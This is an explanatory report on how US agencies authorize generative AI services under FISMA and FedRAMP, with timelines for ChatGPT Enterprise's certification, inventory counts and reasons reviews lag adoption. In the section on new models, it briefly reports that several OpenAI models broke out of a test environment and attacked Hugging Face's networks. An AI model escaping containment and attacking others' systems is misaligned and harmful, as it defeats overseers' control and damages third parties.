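# Government Use of Generative AI Ahead of Security Authorization

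## What must be approved before a US agency uses an AI service?

Before a US federal agency runs a computer system, a senior agency official must accept the security risk in writing. This acceptance is called an authority to operate (ATO), and the person who signs it is the authorizing official. The requirement applies to chatbots as well as payroll databases, because both put government information on machines that someone could break into. Most generative AI products reach agencies as commercial cloud services, which usually undergo a second review by the Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program (FedRAMP). This central office examines a cloud service once so that each agency does not have to start its own review from scratch.

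Federal employees gained access to generative AI faster than agencies could complete these reviews. Staff could open free chatbots in a browser, and from 2025 vendors offered agencies enterprise versions for a dollar or less. Whether a use broke a rule depends on which approval was missing, but announcements often treat several approvals as one. The rules come from two statutes, White House policy and a set of technical standards.

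### The duty on each agency

The Federal Information Security Modernization Act of 2014 (FISMA), which updated a 2002 law of almost the same name, makes the head of each agency responsible for protecting the agency's information in proportion to the harm a breach would do. This duty applies even when a contractor owns the machines. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) writes the technical standards, including details such as encryption settings that the statute leaves out. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that oversees agency management, requires the authorization to operate (ATO) through its Circular A-130.

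NIST's Risk Management Framework arranges the work in seven steps:

1. Prepare: the agency settles who is responsible and how much risk it will tolerate.
2. Categorize: it rates the system by the harm a failure could cause.
3. Select: it chooses security controls to match that rating.
4. Implement: it puts the controls in place.
5. Assess: an assessor tests whether they work.
6. Authorize: the authorizing official reads the results and signs the ATO, or refuses.
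7. Monitor: the agency keeps checking for as long as the system runs.

The controls in the third step come from NIST's Special Publication 800-53, a catalogue now in its fifth revision, with more than a thousand entries in 20 families. Separate entries cover how an agency opens and closes user accounts, which events a system logs, and how staff restore data after a failure. No system needs all of the controls, so a companion volume, SP 800-53B, lists a starting set for each level of impact, which the agency then adjusts to its own case.

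The levels are Low, Moderate and High. Under a NIST standard called FIPS 199, an agency assesses the harm that would follow if it lost the confidentiality, integrity or availability of the information. Limited harm rates Low, serious harm Moderate, and severe or catastrophic harm High. The highest of the three ratings sets the level of the whole system. In the standard's examples, routine administrative information with nothing private in it rates Low, contract details rate Moderate before the agency opens the purchase to bids, and highly sensitive investigative files at a law enforcement body rate High. Another example is a web server that holds only public information, which rates Moderate because somebody could alter the pages or take them offline.

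A chatbot's impact level therefore depends on how an agency uses it. An agency that uses a chatbot to edit press releases would categorize its system differently from an agency that uses the same product to summarize investigative files.

### What FedRAMP adds

Cloud services made this procedure wasteful, because agencies that bought the same e-mail service each had to collect evidence about the same data centres. OMB created FedRAMP in December 2011 to stop the duplication. GAO's *Cloud Security* (2024), a report from the audit office of Congress, describes FedRAMP's aims as adequate security for cloud services and lower operating costs.

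FedRAMP had been based on an OMB memo for eleven years when Congress passed the FedRAMP Authorization Act in December 2022. The Act placed the programme inside the General Services Administration (GSA), the government's purchasing and property agency. It also directed OMB to define which cloud services fall within FedRAMP's scope and to require agencies to obtain a FedRAMP authorization for them. Under the U.S. Code's *Title 44* as of March 2026, the Act expires on 23 December 2027.

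OMB's director carried out the instruction in *Modernizing the Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program (FedRAMP)* (Young, 2024), commonly known as M-24-15. It replaced the 2011 memo and set the rules that still apply. Agencies must obtain and maintain a FedRAMP authorization for any cloud service in scope, reuse one another's security material as far as they can, send FedRAMP a copy of the ATO letter when they rely on its review, and report what the work costs.

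The provider documents its security and pays a private firm, called a third-party assessor, to check its claims. FedRAMP's staff at GSA then decide whether the resulting package meets the programme's requirements. A board of up to seven senior federal officials sets those requirements, but under M-24-15 it takes no part in decisions on individual packages. The agency that wants the service reviews the package for its intended use, tests the parts it must configure itself, and submits the package and test results to its authorizing official.

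FedRAMP has no power to punish an agency that skips these approvals. In its *Federal Agencies* guidance, FedRAMP describes enforcement as the responsibility of OMB, inspectors general and GAO, which all work through audits. Those audits happen late and don't cover everything. Nine agencies reported to GAO that they were using cloud services without FedRAMP authorization, and OMB had still not set up the compliance monitoring that GAO had recommended.

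The Act saves agencies work mainly through the *presumption of adequacy*. Under Title 44 of the U.S. Code, an agency considering an ATO must presume that the security assessment in a FedRAMP package is good enough to use. An authorizing official can therefore rely on the package's evidence instead of re-testing, for example, the provider's encryption, but must still decide whether the risk of using the service with the agency's data is acceptable, and may decide that it is not.

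Young's memo ties the presumption to an impact level, so a package reviewed at Moderate supports an ATO at Moderate or below. The presumption lasts only while the provider keeps up its continuing security reports. An agency may also set it aside if the agency has a "demonstrable need" for more security than the package covers, such as a special legal duty, or if the package has large deficiencies. Under rules that took effect on 4 July 2026, an agency must not ask a certified provider for extra material unless the agency head or a delegate finds such a need and notifies FedRAMP (FedRAMP, 2026). It may still ask clarifying questions. This spares providers a great deal of repetition, but when FedRAMP's reviewers miss a weakness, every agency that relies on the package is exposed to it.

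### The new labels of 2026

Until May 2026, FedRAMP called its own finding an "authorization", the same word agencies use in "authorization to operate" (ATO). FedRAMP's *Changelog* (2026) records that a preview of the new rules on 4 May made "FedRAMP Certification" the single official label. FedRAMP made the change because, according to its *What's Changing in 2026*, far too many people inside and outside government wrongly believed that a FedRAMP authorization accepted the risk for every agency at once. The statute still uses the old term but defines it as a "certification" that a service has completed FedRAMP's process, so the new name is closer to the legal meaning.

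FedRAMP also stopped labelling cloud services Low, Moderate and High. Certified services now carry a class from A to D.

| Class | Where FedRAMP considers the evidence adequate | Nearest old label |
|---|---|---|
| A | Pilots, testing, public information, very few users | FedRAMP Ready, a status short of authorization |
| B | Most Low systems; some Moderate or High ones with extra safeguards | Low |
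| C | Most Low and Moderate systems; some High ones with extra safeguards | Moderate |
| D | Most systems at any level | High |

A FedRAMP class indicates how much security information the provider has promised to supply and how often, not how good its security is. In its explanation of the classes, FedRAMP notes that many cloud companies with first-rate security will pay only for Class A or B, because more reporting would push the government price above the commercial one.

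FedRAMP warns agencies in the same place not to treat the classes as one-for-one replacements for the impact levels. Its 30 July 2026 notice to vendors is less careful and introduces Class B as an updated Low and Class C as the replacement for Moderate (FedRAMP, 2026). That shorthand does no harm to a vendor choosing how much paperwork to take on, but it would mislead an agency that relied on it. FISMA still requires the agency to rate its own system as Low, Moderate or High, and the class on the vendor's certificate is not a substitute for that rating.

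### When the law requires FedRAMP

The requirement applies to cloud services that create, collect, process, store or maintain unclassified federal information on an agency's behalf, unless the service is a national security system or an exclusion applies. M-24-15 excludes systems that serve only one agency's operations and are not offered as a shared service. It also excludes social media, search engines, services that supply commercial information without collecting any from the government, and minor services whose compromise would pose negligible risk. FedRAMP's board can add other exclusions if the Federal Chief Information Officer agrees.

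The certification requirement comes from the memo. The Act tells agencies only to "promote" services that meet FedRAMP's requirements, and leaves it to OMB to make certification compulsory. The difference is small in practice because agencies have to follow OMB's guidance here, but OMB could change the requirement without a vote in Congress.

Whether an AI service falls within FedRAMP's scope depends on how the agency uses it. FedRAMP's scope guidance gives the example of an AI coding assistant. Using it on a private code repository is in scope, because the assistant reads information that the agency restricts, but using it on code the agency has already published is not. Public chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Grok are also out of scope when staff enter only public or non-sensitive information. FedRAMP classifies them as "search engines", a category in the 2024 memo M-24-15. That is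 a generous reading of the term, though the memo did give FedRAMP the job of interpreting the categories.

For harder cases, FedRAMP asks whether the service will handle information that the agency has a legal duty to oversee, whether it needs a centrally administered agency account, whether it will connect to the agency's log-in and security systems, and whether other agencies could reasonably be expected to use it too. The use is in scope if all four answers are yes and out of scope if all are no. For anything in between, FedRAMP says "it's complicated". For an enterprise chatbot used for ordinary office work, all four answers would usually be yes. A free chatbot in a browser is harder to place, because an employee can enter either a published regulation or a citizen's medical history, and only the employee's judgment prevents the latter.

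Agencies keep a good deal of authority of their own:

- Only the agency can decide whether its use is in scope. FedRAMP publishes no list of exempt products.
- An agency may sign an ATO for a service that has no certification yet. Under Rev5, the older FedRAMP process, one route to certification *starts* with an agency's ATO, and FedRAMP's review follows. M-24-15 requires the certification for services in scope but fixes no general deadline for it to follow the ATO.
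- An agency may run software inside its own cloud account, for itself alone, without a FedRAMP certification for that software. The underlying cloud platform still needs one. An AI model that an agency hosts for its own staff would seem to fit this description.
- An agency may use a certified service in a more sensitive system than its label suggests, if it adds safeguards, and it may turn down a certified service altogether.

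An agency may not skip the authorization to operate (ATO), even when its use of an AI service falls outside FedRAMP's scope. FISMA still applies wherever the agency's own information and systems are involved, and under FedRAMP's *Agency Specific Rules*, the programme's rules do not replace FISMA or Circular A-130.

### A listing, a price, a certification and an ATO

Announcements about government AI tend to blur four events, each of which settles a different matter.

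| Event | Who decides | What it settles |
|---|---|---|
| Listing on a GSA schedule | GSA | Agencies can order the product on contract terms that GSA has already agreed |
| Negotiated price | GSA and the vendor | What agencies pay, and until when |
| FedRAMP certification | FedRAMP | Agencies can reuse the provider's security evidence |
| ATO | The agency's authorizing official | The agency accepts the risk of a stated use with stated data |

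These approvals are easy to confuse because GSA presents several of them together on *Buy SI*, its page for agencies that want to purchase AI. *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that a presidential order of 29 September 2026 told agencies to use that name, abbreviated here as "SI", without changing AI's legal definition. The page lists chatbots with prices from OneGov, GSA's programme of government-wide deals. It requires cloud providers to be FedRAMP-authorized or in the process of becoming so, so a product can be listed and priced without being certified. It then tells buyers to ask their own security teams about an ATO or a "FedRAMP provisional ATO", although the latter term belongs to the arrangement that M-24-15 replaced in 2024.

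A hypothetical case shows how the four fit together. A pensions agency wants to use a chatbot called Quill to draft replies to claimants' letters. The letters contain names, bank details and medical histories, and the agency rates the system that handles them as Moderate.

In January a reseller adds Quill to a GSA schedule, so the agency can order it without negotiating a contract from scratch. In March GSA announces a price of one dollar per agency for a year, and the pensions agency buys it. The vendor could technically open accounts for the whole staff the same day. But staff may not put claimants' letters into Quill after either step, because nobody has reviewed its security for the agency.

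In July FedRAMP certifies Quill at Class C, and the vendor calls it approved for government use in a press release, but agency staff still can't enter claimants' letters into it. The agency's security team has work left to do, though it can now presume that the assessment in the certification package is adequate. FedRAMP's *Initial Agency Authorization* sets out the team's next steps. The team checks which features the certification covers. Chat and document upload are covered but a new web-browsing tool is not, so the team turns browsing off. It also connects Quill to the agency's log-in system, sends the activity logs to the agency's security monitors, sets how long Quill keeps conversations, trains the staff, and tests that all of this works.

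In October the authorizing official reads the results and signs the ATO. It covers the agency's correspondence system, with Quill as one service inside it; FedRAMP tells agencies never to write a standalone ATO for a cloud product. Once the ATO takes effect, either at signature or on a later date it sets, staff may enter claimants' letters into Quill through their agency accounts, using only the features and kinds of data that the ATO lists. Fraud investigation files are not on the list, and entering a claimant's letter into a personal Quill account is still unlawful.

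Staff could have used Quill for some work before October. Published rules and press releases contain nothing to protect, so the agency could have let staff use Quill with them from the start, as a use outside FedRAMP's scope. It could also have run a short pilot with public or negligible-impact information, if its own policy permitted pilots and it set the users, data, length and prohibited uses beforehand. FedRAMP says a pilot does not waive any authorization, privacy, purchasing or records requirements.

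The official can also sign before the service is certified. If the pensions agency had sponsored Quill through the older Rev5 route, its official might have signed in May, two months before the certification. The agency could then have started putting claimants' letters into Quill, relying on its own assessment, with the official accepting the risk.

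## How far has use run ahead of approval?

Staff can get ahead of approval by using a tool that has no authorization to operate (ATO), one that has an ATO but no FedRAMP certification, or one that has changed since it received both.

*Unapproved use* means staff doing government work with a tool that no ATO covers. In the Quill example, a caseworker who pasted a claimant's letter into a personal account in February would be doing this. Agencies keep few records of such use because it happens in private accounts, and much of the evidence comes from surveys.

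*Agency-only approval* means an authorizing official has signed an ATO for a service that FedRAMP has not certified, as the pensions agency's official could have done in May.

*Post-approval change* is when a provider adds a new model or feature to a certified service after the assessment. If Quill's vendor switched to a new model in November, claimants' letters would go to a model that nobody had tested when the official signed off in October.

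One product can be in all three positions at once, in different agencies. A single figure for "the gap" would therefore count lawful decisions together with breaches of the rules.

### ChatGPT Enterprise

The best-documented case is ChatGPT Enterprise, OpenAI's chatbot for large organisations. On 6 August 2025, GSA announced that each participating federal agency could have it for a year for one dollar. FedRAMP had not yet certified the product or begun to review it.

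| Date | Event | Days after the deal |
|---|---|---|
| 6 August 2025 | GSA announces the one-dollar deal | 0 |
| 18 August 2025 | FedRAMP publishes criteria for giving AI services priority | 12 |
| 2 September 2025 | FedRAMP puts ChatGPT Enterprise on the priority list and starts its review | 27 |
| Early November 2025 | OpenAI's planned date for a Low authorization | About 90 |
| 9 January 2026 | Date beside "FedRAMP Certified" in the marketplace | 156 |
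| 27 April 2026 | OpenAI announces a Moderate authorization | 264 |
| 10 July 2026 | Federal customers get the GPT-5.6 models | 338 |

The August criteria gave priority for security review only to products that agencies could already buy through GSA's schedule. To qualify, a product also had to be a chatbot meant for routine use by federal workers, and the company had to be able to meet the requirements of FedRAMP 20x, the newer review process, within two months (FedRAMP, 2025).

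OpenAI missed the two-month target, as the January date came 129 days after the priority listing. A government shutdown from 1 October to 13 November accounts for part of the delay, because FedRAMP could not meet with providers during it. FedRAMP's *20x Phase 1 Recap* also describes more demand than the staff could handle, with 26 complete submissions in that pilot and only 13 finished reviews. Even excluding the shutdown's roughly 43 days, the review took nearly three months.

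The FedRAMP marketplace lists ChatGPT Enterprise as "Certified", with the date 9 January 2026 and "Class C (Moderate)". The date almost certainly marks a Low authorization, and the class reflects a later Moderate one. ChatGPT Enterprise can't have reached Moderate in January, because FedRAMP (2026) dates the first authorizations from its Moderate pilot to 6 March. The earlier pilot granted only Low authorizations, and OpenAI had planned to get Low first.

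Nextgov/FCW's *OpenAI's advanced models have gone live for government use* (2026) dates the first certification of a government version of ChatGPT to January 2025. The year should probably be 2026, because FedScoop's *ChatGPT gets one step closer to widespread government use* reported that the FedRAMP marketplace still listed ChatGPT as "in process" in September 2025.

Which lag matters depends on the data a system handles. From January, 156 days after the deal, an authorizing official could presume that the FedRAMP assessment was adequate for a Low system. For a Moderate system, such as the one that handles the pensions agency's letters, the official had to wait until April, 264 days after the deal, or rely on the agency's own assessment. The 264 days end at OpenAI's announcement. Nextgov/FCW also places the Moderate authorization in April, so the true lag could be up to 26 days shorter.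 The Moderate certification was in place for a little over five months before the one-dollar offer ended on 30 September 2026.

Counting from the deal also understates the wait. OpenAI had already asked USAID, the foreign aid agency and its first enterprise customer, for help with the FedRAMP process, according to FedScoop. The administration then largely shut USAID down. Priority under FedRAMP 20x removed the need for an agency sponsor.

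Certification also covered separate versions with fewer features than the product on general sale, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Enterprise and API Platform for FedRAMP*. The web version supports only the basic chat mode. An agency that opened ordinary commercial accounts in autumn 2025 would presumably have had to move its staff to the FedRAMP version before relying on the certification.

### One day for a new model

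Once the service was certified, new models reached agencies much faster. In its April announcement, OpenAI (2026) listed GPT-5.5 among the models agencies could use in its FedRAMP environment. The company released the GPT-5.6 family to the public on 9 July 2026, and an OpenAI spokesperson told Nextgov/FCW that federal customers had it one day later. By late July, the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) had given its whole staff access to several of the models.

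OpenAI supplied the models under its existing certification. A source familiar with the release told Nextgov/FCW that FedRAMP certifies the cloud service listed in the marketplace, which implies that a new model inside the service needs no separate certification. OpenAI said it would add features through FedRAMP's Significant Change Notification process, which providers use to report changes to an already certified service.

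The rules currently allow this kind of post-approval change, which keeps agencies from getting stuck with last year's model. Much of what an assessor checked in the spring, such as log-in controls and encryption, could stay the same when the model changes, but the model's behaviour may differ. Nextgov/FCW reported in the same article that several OpenAI models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, had broken out of a test environment and attacked the networks of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. An agency that had signed its ATO in May could not have considered that incident.

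### Does a missing certification mean a missing approval?

Defenders of early adoption are right that using a service before FedRAMP certifies it does not necessarily mean using it without approval. An agency may sign an authorization to operate (ATO) before FedRAMP certification, so one that did this for ChatGPT Enterprise in September 2025 made a lawful decision, regardless of how strong its evidence was. It did need the ATO. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026) lists, among the steps in OMB's guidance on buying AI, that agencies should obtain an ATO before they deploy an AI system or service.

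OpenAI took this view in April, when it said that use of the certified product was subject to each agency's own policies and authorization decisions. The certification on 27 April did not give an ATO for ChatGPT Enterprise to any agency that lacked one.

An agency that first got the product through the one-dollar deal could therefore have used it under its own approval for at most 156 days before the first FedRAMP certification. Agencies that were OpenAI customers before the deal, as USAID had been, could have started earlier. The dates do not show how many agencies signed an ATO in those 156 days, or how many opened accounts without one.

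### Gemini, Claude and Grok

GSA also reported government-wide agreements with Google and Anthropic in August 2025, according to GAO. Will (2026) reports in *FedRAMP 20x picks up steam with first full ‘Class C’ certification* that, in early November 2026, Google's Gemini for Government had a Class B pilot certification under 20x, comparable to the old Low level. Products from Anthropic, which makes Claude, were among the nearly 100 that had begun the 20x process. Will gives no certification date for either company and does not mention Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI.

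The dated records on Grok cover its sale but not its security. FedScoop reported that by early September 2025 a reseller had added Grok to an offering on GSA's schedule, removed it, and then listed it again after the White House told GSA to restore it.

The time from each deal to a 20x certification is not a fair basis for ranking the companies, because they already had different routes to government customers. Anthropic and OpenAI had typically reached them through cloud providers that FedRAMP had already reviewed, while Google already had a large cloud business with the government. An agency could therefore have used Claude inside a certified cloud while Anthropic had no certification for a product of its own. Anthropic's case is further complicated by a political dispute in which the administration ordered agencies to stop using its software after the company refused to allow military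 use of its AI for surveillance and autonomous weapons, according to Government Executive's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026).

### What the yearly inventories count

Most government-wide figures on federal AI come from inventories that agencies file with OMB each year. OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025) defines a use case as a specific scenario in which an agency designs, develops, buys or uses AI to carry out its mission. Agencies must list uses that are in development, being piloted, in operation, or dropped since the previous inventory. The inventories exclude national security systems and most basic and applied research.

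The Department of Defense and the intelligence agencies are exempt. Defense officials reported 378 use cases as of February 2026, according to a separate review, GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, published that October.

Inventory entries have no field for the number of users. A trial with five analysts and a chatbot for a whole department each count as one use case.

The 2025 inventory, which OMB completed in April 2026, contains 3,611 use cases. Government Executive puts the growth from 2024 at 105%, using an earlier count of 1,757. *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026), from the think tank Brookings, puts it at 69%, which matches the 2,133 entries that the 2024 inventory eventually reached, according to FedScoop. The 69% figure is better because it compares two complete inventories.

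Some of that growth comes from better reporting. NASA went from 18 use cases to 425, which a spokeswoman attributed to changes in reporting, including the addition of research and development uses (FedScoop, *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*). Without NASA, the government's total still rose by about half, from 2,115 to 3,186. Agencies had deployed or were piloting 1,818 use cases, about half of the full list, according to Global Government Forum's *Number of AI use cases in the US federal government* (2026).

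These totals cover every kind of AI. For *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), GAO reviewed the AI inventories of 11 agencies and confirmed with each agency which entries used generative AI. Generative AI use cases rose from 32 in 2023 to 282 in 2024, while all AI use cases at the same agencies roughly doubled, from 571 to 1,110.

Many of the 282 were still plans. In 84 cases the agency had written down a need and some requirements, and another 75 were in acquisition or development. Agencies were testing or operating the other 123 (44% of the total), or had already retired them. The ninefold increase is good evidence that agencies wanted generative AI, but projects that were only planned can't be counted as use ahead of approval.

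The inventories are weakest on ordinary office use of chatbots. OMB lets agencies report 20 common uses of commercial AI collectively, by certifying that each use exists somewhere in the agency. The list includes drafting documents, summarizing long reports, transcribing meetings and writing code. An agency where 40 people draft memos with ChatGPT and one where 40,000 do so could give the same answer. Some agencies volunteer more. The Department of Energy's *DOE AI Use Case Inventory*, for example, includes estimated licence counts for these common uses, though these measure how many people could use a tool rather than how many do.

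### Access is not use

In April 2026, Eric Ueland, OMB's deputy director for management, said in remarks quoted by FedScoop that more than three-quarters of the 24 largest agencies had reported deploying a major chatbot to at least 10,000 employees each in 2025. If so, at least 190,000 federal employees had access to one.

OpenAI's figure is much larger. The company said in September 2026 that over one million government employees already had access to ChatGPT through existing agreements, according to *OpenAI, GSA strike OneGov deal for ChatGPT through 2028* (Will, 2026). The new deal would extend access to about 23 million people across federal, state, local and tribal government.

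OpenAI's figure counts everyone with access, whether they have never logged in, use the chatbot every day but only on published regulations, or enter medical records. It comes from a supplier's announcement of a new contract and is not broken down by date. By September 2026 ChatGPT Enterprise had been certified at Moderate for months, so many of the million may have had accounts that an ATO covered. The figure is evidence that ChatGPT had spread widely through government, but it doesn't measure how many people used it before approval or what data they entered.

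In November 2026, FedRAMP announced that products with 20x pilot certifications had already seen "wide-scale usage across government". In the same sentence, which Will quotes, it admitted that it lacked the data to show this usage in its marketplace. The claim may well be true, but without the data, nobody outside the programme can check it or see which agencies are involved.

The public can also see less than before. On 17 July, the marketplace stopped showing how often agencies reuse a certification, according to its changelog (FedRAMP, 2026). The entry for ChatGPT Enterprise still gives the total number of agency letters approving its use (ATO letters), which is one. The total is probably this low because it now leaves out most reuse, or because agencies have not sent FedRAMP the letters OMB's 2024 memo requires, rather than because only one agency has approved the product.

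OMB's inventory form comes closest to measuring the gap directly, because it includes questions about whether each use case has an associated ATO and which system the ATO covers. An analyst could count the uses in operation without an ATO, but the count would be incomplete because OMB does not require agencies to answer every question for every use case, and agencies report common office uses collectively, without the form. The form also has no question about FedRAMP certification, so its data cannot distinguish agency-only approval from use of a certified service. Unofficial use, such as an employee pasting a case file into a private chatbot account, is unlikely to appear in any inventory.

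Agencies also left some of OMB's required questions about risk controls unanswered for more than 85% of the high-impact uses in operation in 2025, according to Brookings. High-impact uses are those with the greatest potential effect on people's rights or safety.

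## Why does review take longer than adoption?

An employee can open a chatbot account in a few minutes, but in October 2024 a company seeking FedRAMP approval for a new cloud service could expect the process to take two to three years, if it found an agency to sponsor it (FedRAMP, 2025). FedRAMP described itself at that time as "a program operating in crisis". Its final review took more than a year, and sometimes nearly two, and the rest of the time passed before it had a package to review.

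### The search for a sponsor

Under Rev5, a provider normally needs an initial agency sponsor. The sponsor reviews the provider's security documents, works through problems with the provider and its assessor, signs an ATO and sends the package to FedRAMP. It must then read the provider's monthly and annual security reports for as long as it uses the service.

Many agencies want to use a product without doing the work of sponsoring it. For its 2024 report, GAO sent questionnaires to six agencies and 13 providers. Four providers said they had struggled to find a sponsor, and five of the six agencies said they lacked the money, staff or time to be one. In FedScoop's *Could a FedRAMP rehaul usher in the US government’s AI age?*, Gordon Bitko of the Information Technology Industry Council, a trade group whose members include OpenAI and Anthropic, says the search takes months or even years. Trade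 groups have an interest in making the process sound slow, but the agencies told GAO much the same thing.

The Joint Authorization Board, made up of the chief information officers of GSA and the defense and homeland security departments, could once approve a service that had no sponsor. By October 2024 that route had been closed for nearly a year. OMB's new policy had replaced the board, but there was no working substitute for the route. Providers could not apply without a sponsor again until FedRAMP opened its 20x pilot to submissions on 30 May 2025. They therefore lacked that option for most of 2024, when agencies' generative AI projects were multiplying.

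Purchasing rules can also make the search for a sponsor circular, because an agency that awards contracts only to certified providers can't become the first customer of an uncertified one. *VA Says FedRAMP Certification Not Required for Cloud Contract Bids* (Edwards, 2026) reports that the Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) clarified in July 2026 that a vendor can win a cloud contract without an existing certification. The clarification matters because VA sponsors many services, but it does not reduce the work of sponsoring one.

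### The written package

A Rev5 package has four main documents. The provider writes a security plan that describes each control. The assessor writes a test plan and then a report on the results, and the provider adds a document that lists the weaknesses found and explains how it will deal with them. FedRAMP requires its own templates, and one provider told GAO that it had to write entirely new documentation to fit them.

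GSA has published notes from the Federal Secure Cloud Advisory Committee, which advises on FedRAMP. The notes include a complaint about "hundreds of pages of explanations". Members disagreed about why reviews took so long. One blamed a shortage of assessors, while another said assessors were not the bottleneck and pointed to "phantom requirements".

Providers often have to change the product as well. Eight of the providers GAO surveyed said these changes were slow and expensive, and several explained that they had built their services for commercial customers. Two had to change how they encrypted data to meet a federal standard. Four had to perform functions such as vulnerability management separately for commercial and government customers.

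FedRAMP later conceded that its requirements had "effectively forced" companies to build government versions that were worse and more expensive than the commercial ones. OpenAI offers a reduced version of ChatGPT Enterprise under its certification, which suggests that this pattern has continued since the old process ended.

### What a review costs

GAO asked six agencies what it cost them to sponsor services from 2020 to 2022. Five gave estimates, and the Department of Labor said it did not track the cost.

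| Agency | Services sponsored | Services with an estimate | Estimated cost per service |
|---|---|---|---|
| Veterans Affairs | 27 | 27 | About $380,000 on average |
| Health and Human Services | 37 | 18 | About $69,000 on average for 16; $16,000 for two |
| Treasury | 9 | 5 | $205,000 to $706,000 |
| Homeland Security | 7 | 7 | $12,000 to $378,000 |
| Small Business Administration | 2 | 2 | About $18,000 on average |

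Eight providers gave estimates too, ranging from $300,000 to $3.7 million and adding up to about $12.4 million, or roughly $1.5 million each.

GAO considered the true costs unclear because hardly anyone had recorded them and respondents counted different things. One provider's figure of about $367,000 covered only its assessor. A small business that reported $3 million included staff, contractors, the assessor and changes to its infrastructure. Homeland Security and the Treasury included the cost of authorizing their own systems that used the service, and Homeland Security also included later annual assessments.

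The ranges therefore don't show that one review cost ten times as much as another. OMB had never told agencies which costs to track, so GAO warned that nobody would know whether reforms were saving money. FedRAMP did not open a consultation on reporting assessment costs until January 2026, according to its changelog.

Cost can deter a small company from applying, but it probably explains little of the delay for the largest AI developers, which can afford a few million dollars. James Andrew Lewis of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a think tank, told FedScoop that many companies would pay for a faster review if they could. These companies needed more of the reviewers' time, but FedRAMP did not offer a way to pay for it.

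### Staff, budget and the queue

A small shortage of reviewers can produce a long wait. If a hypothetical office receives ten packages a month and can review eight, its backlog grows by two a month and reaches 24 after a year. A package that arrives at that point waits three months while the staff clear the 24 ahead of it. After a second year the wait is six months, even though each review takes no longer than it did at the start.

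In October 2024, FedRAMP had nearly 90 services waiting and planned to finish 50 in the coming fiscal year. At that rate, the last service in line would have waited about 21 months, which is consistent with FedRAMP's statement that final reviews sometimes took nearly two years.

FedRAMP's budget then fell by half. The figures below come from Nextgov's *GSA launches second phase of FedRAMP 20x backed by OMB* (2025) and a public FedRAMP roadmap (2025). Each US fiscal year starts in October of the previous calendar year.

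| Fiscal year | Budget | Staff, including contractors |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | About $24 million, of which $6 million was temporary pandemic-relief money | |
| 2025, as first planned | About $22 million | 80 in January 2025 |
| 2025, after the cut | About $11 million | 20 in July, 28 in September |
| 2026, as planned | About $10 million | Target of 43 |

FedRAMP's staffing was at its lowest in the month before GSA announced the one-dollar ChatGPT deal. A federal hiring freeze made new posts hard to fill even with money for them, and FedRAMP named hiring and keeping qualified staff as its biggest risk. Such a small team also depends heavily on its director, Pete Waterman. He said in September 2025 that he had considered quitting the previous December because the overhaul had too little support, FedScoop reported. In August 2026 GSA put him on leave for several weeks after he commented on veterans'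 preference in hiring, according to *FedRAMP Director Pete Waterman reinstated at GSA after weeks of leave* (Will, 2026).

FedRAMP cleared its Rev5 backlog in the same year that it lost most of its staff. In fiscal 2025 it completed 131 Rev5 authorizations instead of the planned 50, while only 77 new services joined the process. Final review time fell to under 30 days.

FedRAMP attributes the recovery it reports to two changes. It moved nearly all its staff onto the backlog, and its board let reviewers stop "trying to eliminate all risk" and check instead that agencies had the information to make their own decisions. The numbers are FedRAMP's own, and it had an interest in presenting the year as a recovery. If they are right, review had been slow more because of what reviewers were looking for than because there were too few of them.

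The new process was also short of staff. When the first 20x pilot ended in September 2025, FedRAMP had finished only half of its reviews. "We didn't have the staff for it," Waterman said in remarks quoted by MeriTalk, a government technology news site.

The government then shut down in October because Congress had not passed a budget. The shutdown stopped FedRAMP's meetings with providers, although staff finished the requirements for the second pilot and rewrote much of the Rev5 guidance. FedRAMP announced in *The Work Continues* (2025) that every planned phase of 20x would slip by about three months, twice the length of the shutdown.

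For about 45% of the time between the one-dollar deal and ChatGPT Enterprise's first certification, FedRAMP either had not begun its review or could not meet with OpenAI because of the government shutdown.

### An attempt to move AI up the queue

FedRAMP had tried to give AI priority before. In October 2023, President Biden's executive order on AI required FedRAMP to set up a way to prioritize important new technologies, starting with generative AI. FedRAMP published a draft, the *Emerging Technology Prioritization Framework* (2024), on 26 January 2024. It covered chatbots, coding tools and image generators, and each category would lose priority once three of its products had been authorized.

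The framework shortened only the wait for FedRAMP's review, by moving listed products near the front of the queue. The review itself would take as long as any other, and FedRAMP had no say over how sponsoring agencies ordered their own work. A company also had to prepare its package, hire an assessor and agree on a route to authorization before it could benefit from priority.

More than 200 comments followed. The final version came out in June 2024, and GSA's *Making access to AI a priority* (2024) describes the changes:

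- The plan grew to as many as twelve services, with a fourth category for products that let agencies build generative AI into their own software.
- Companies would submit model cards, which are short documents on a model's intended uses and limits, instead of scores on set benchmarks.
- A company could train its general AI models on government data only if the agency opted in.

Applications were due by 31 August. President Trump took office on 20 January 2025 and revoked Biden's order. Eight days later, FedRAMP cited the revocation and removed the framework, which had been in force for seven months, from its website.

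In spring 2025, FedScoop found that the FedRAMP marketplace listed none of the prominent generative AI start-ups, even as having products under review. OpenAI and Anthropic had not announced sponsors, and FedRAMP's prioritization framework did little for companies that lacked the sponsor needed to join the queue. It could still have helped large cloud companies with sponsors, which could have applied for their own AI products.

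For nearly seven months after it removed the framework, FedRAMP had no published scheme for prioritizing AI. GSA announced the ChatGPT deal during that gap.

### New models during a review

AI products also change faster than most of the software that FedRAMP was designed for. Suppose, for illustration, that a review takes twelve months and the developer releases a major new model every four. If the company submits a model on the day it is released, that model will be three releases behind when the review ends and agencies may use it.

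This assumes that each new model needs its own approval. Under the older rules, a large change to an authorized service did require one. The Business Software Alliance, a trade group, estimated in December 2023 that approving such a change took 4 to 12 months, on top of 12 to 18 months for the original review. Peter Guerra of Oracle, which sells cloud services to the government, told FedScoop that his company kept adding AI services to its commercial cloud, and that each then had to join FedRAMP's queue.

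FedRAMP's newer notification process removes this wait for many changes to certified services, but a product waiting for its first certification can still fall behind, as in the illustration.

### Who benefits from speed?

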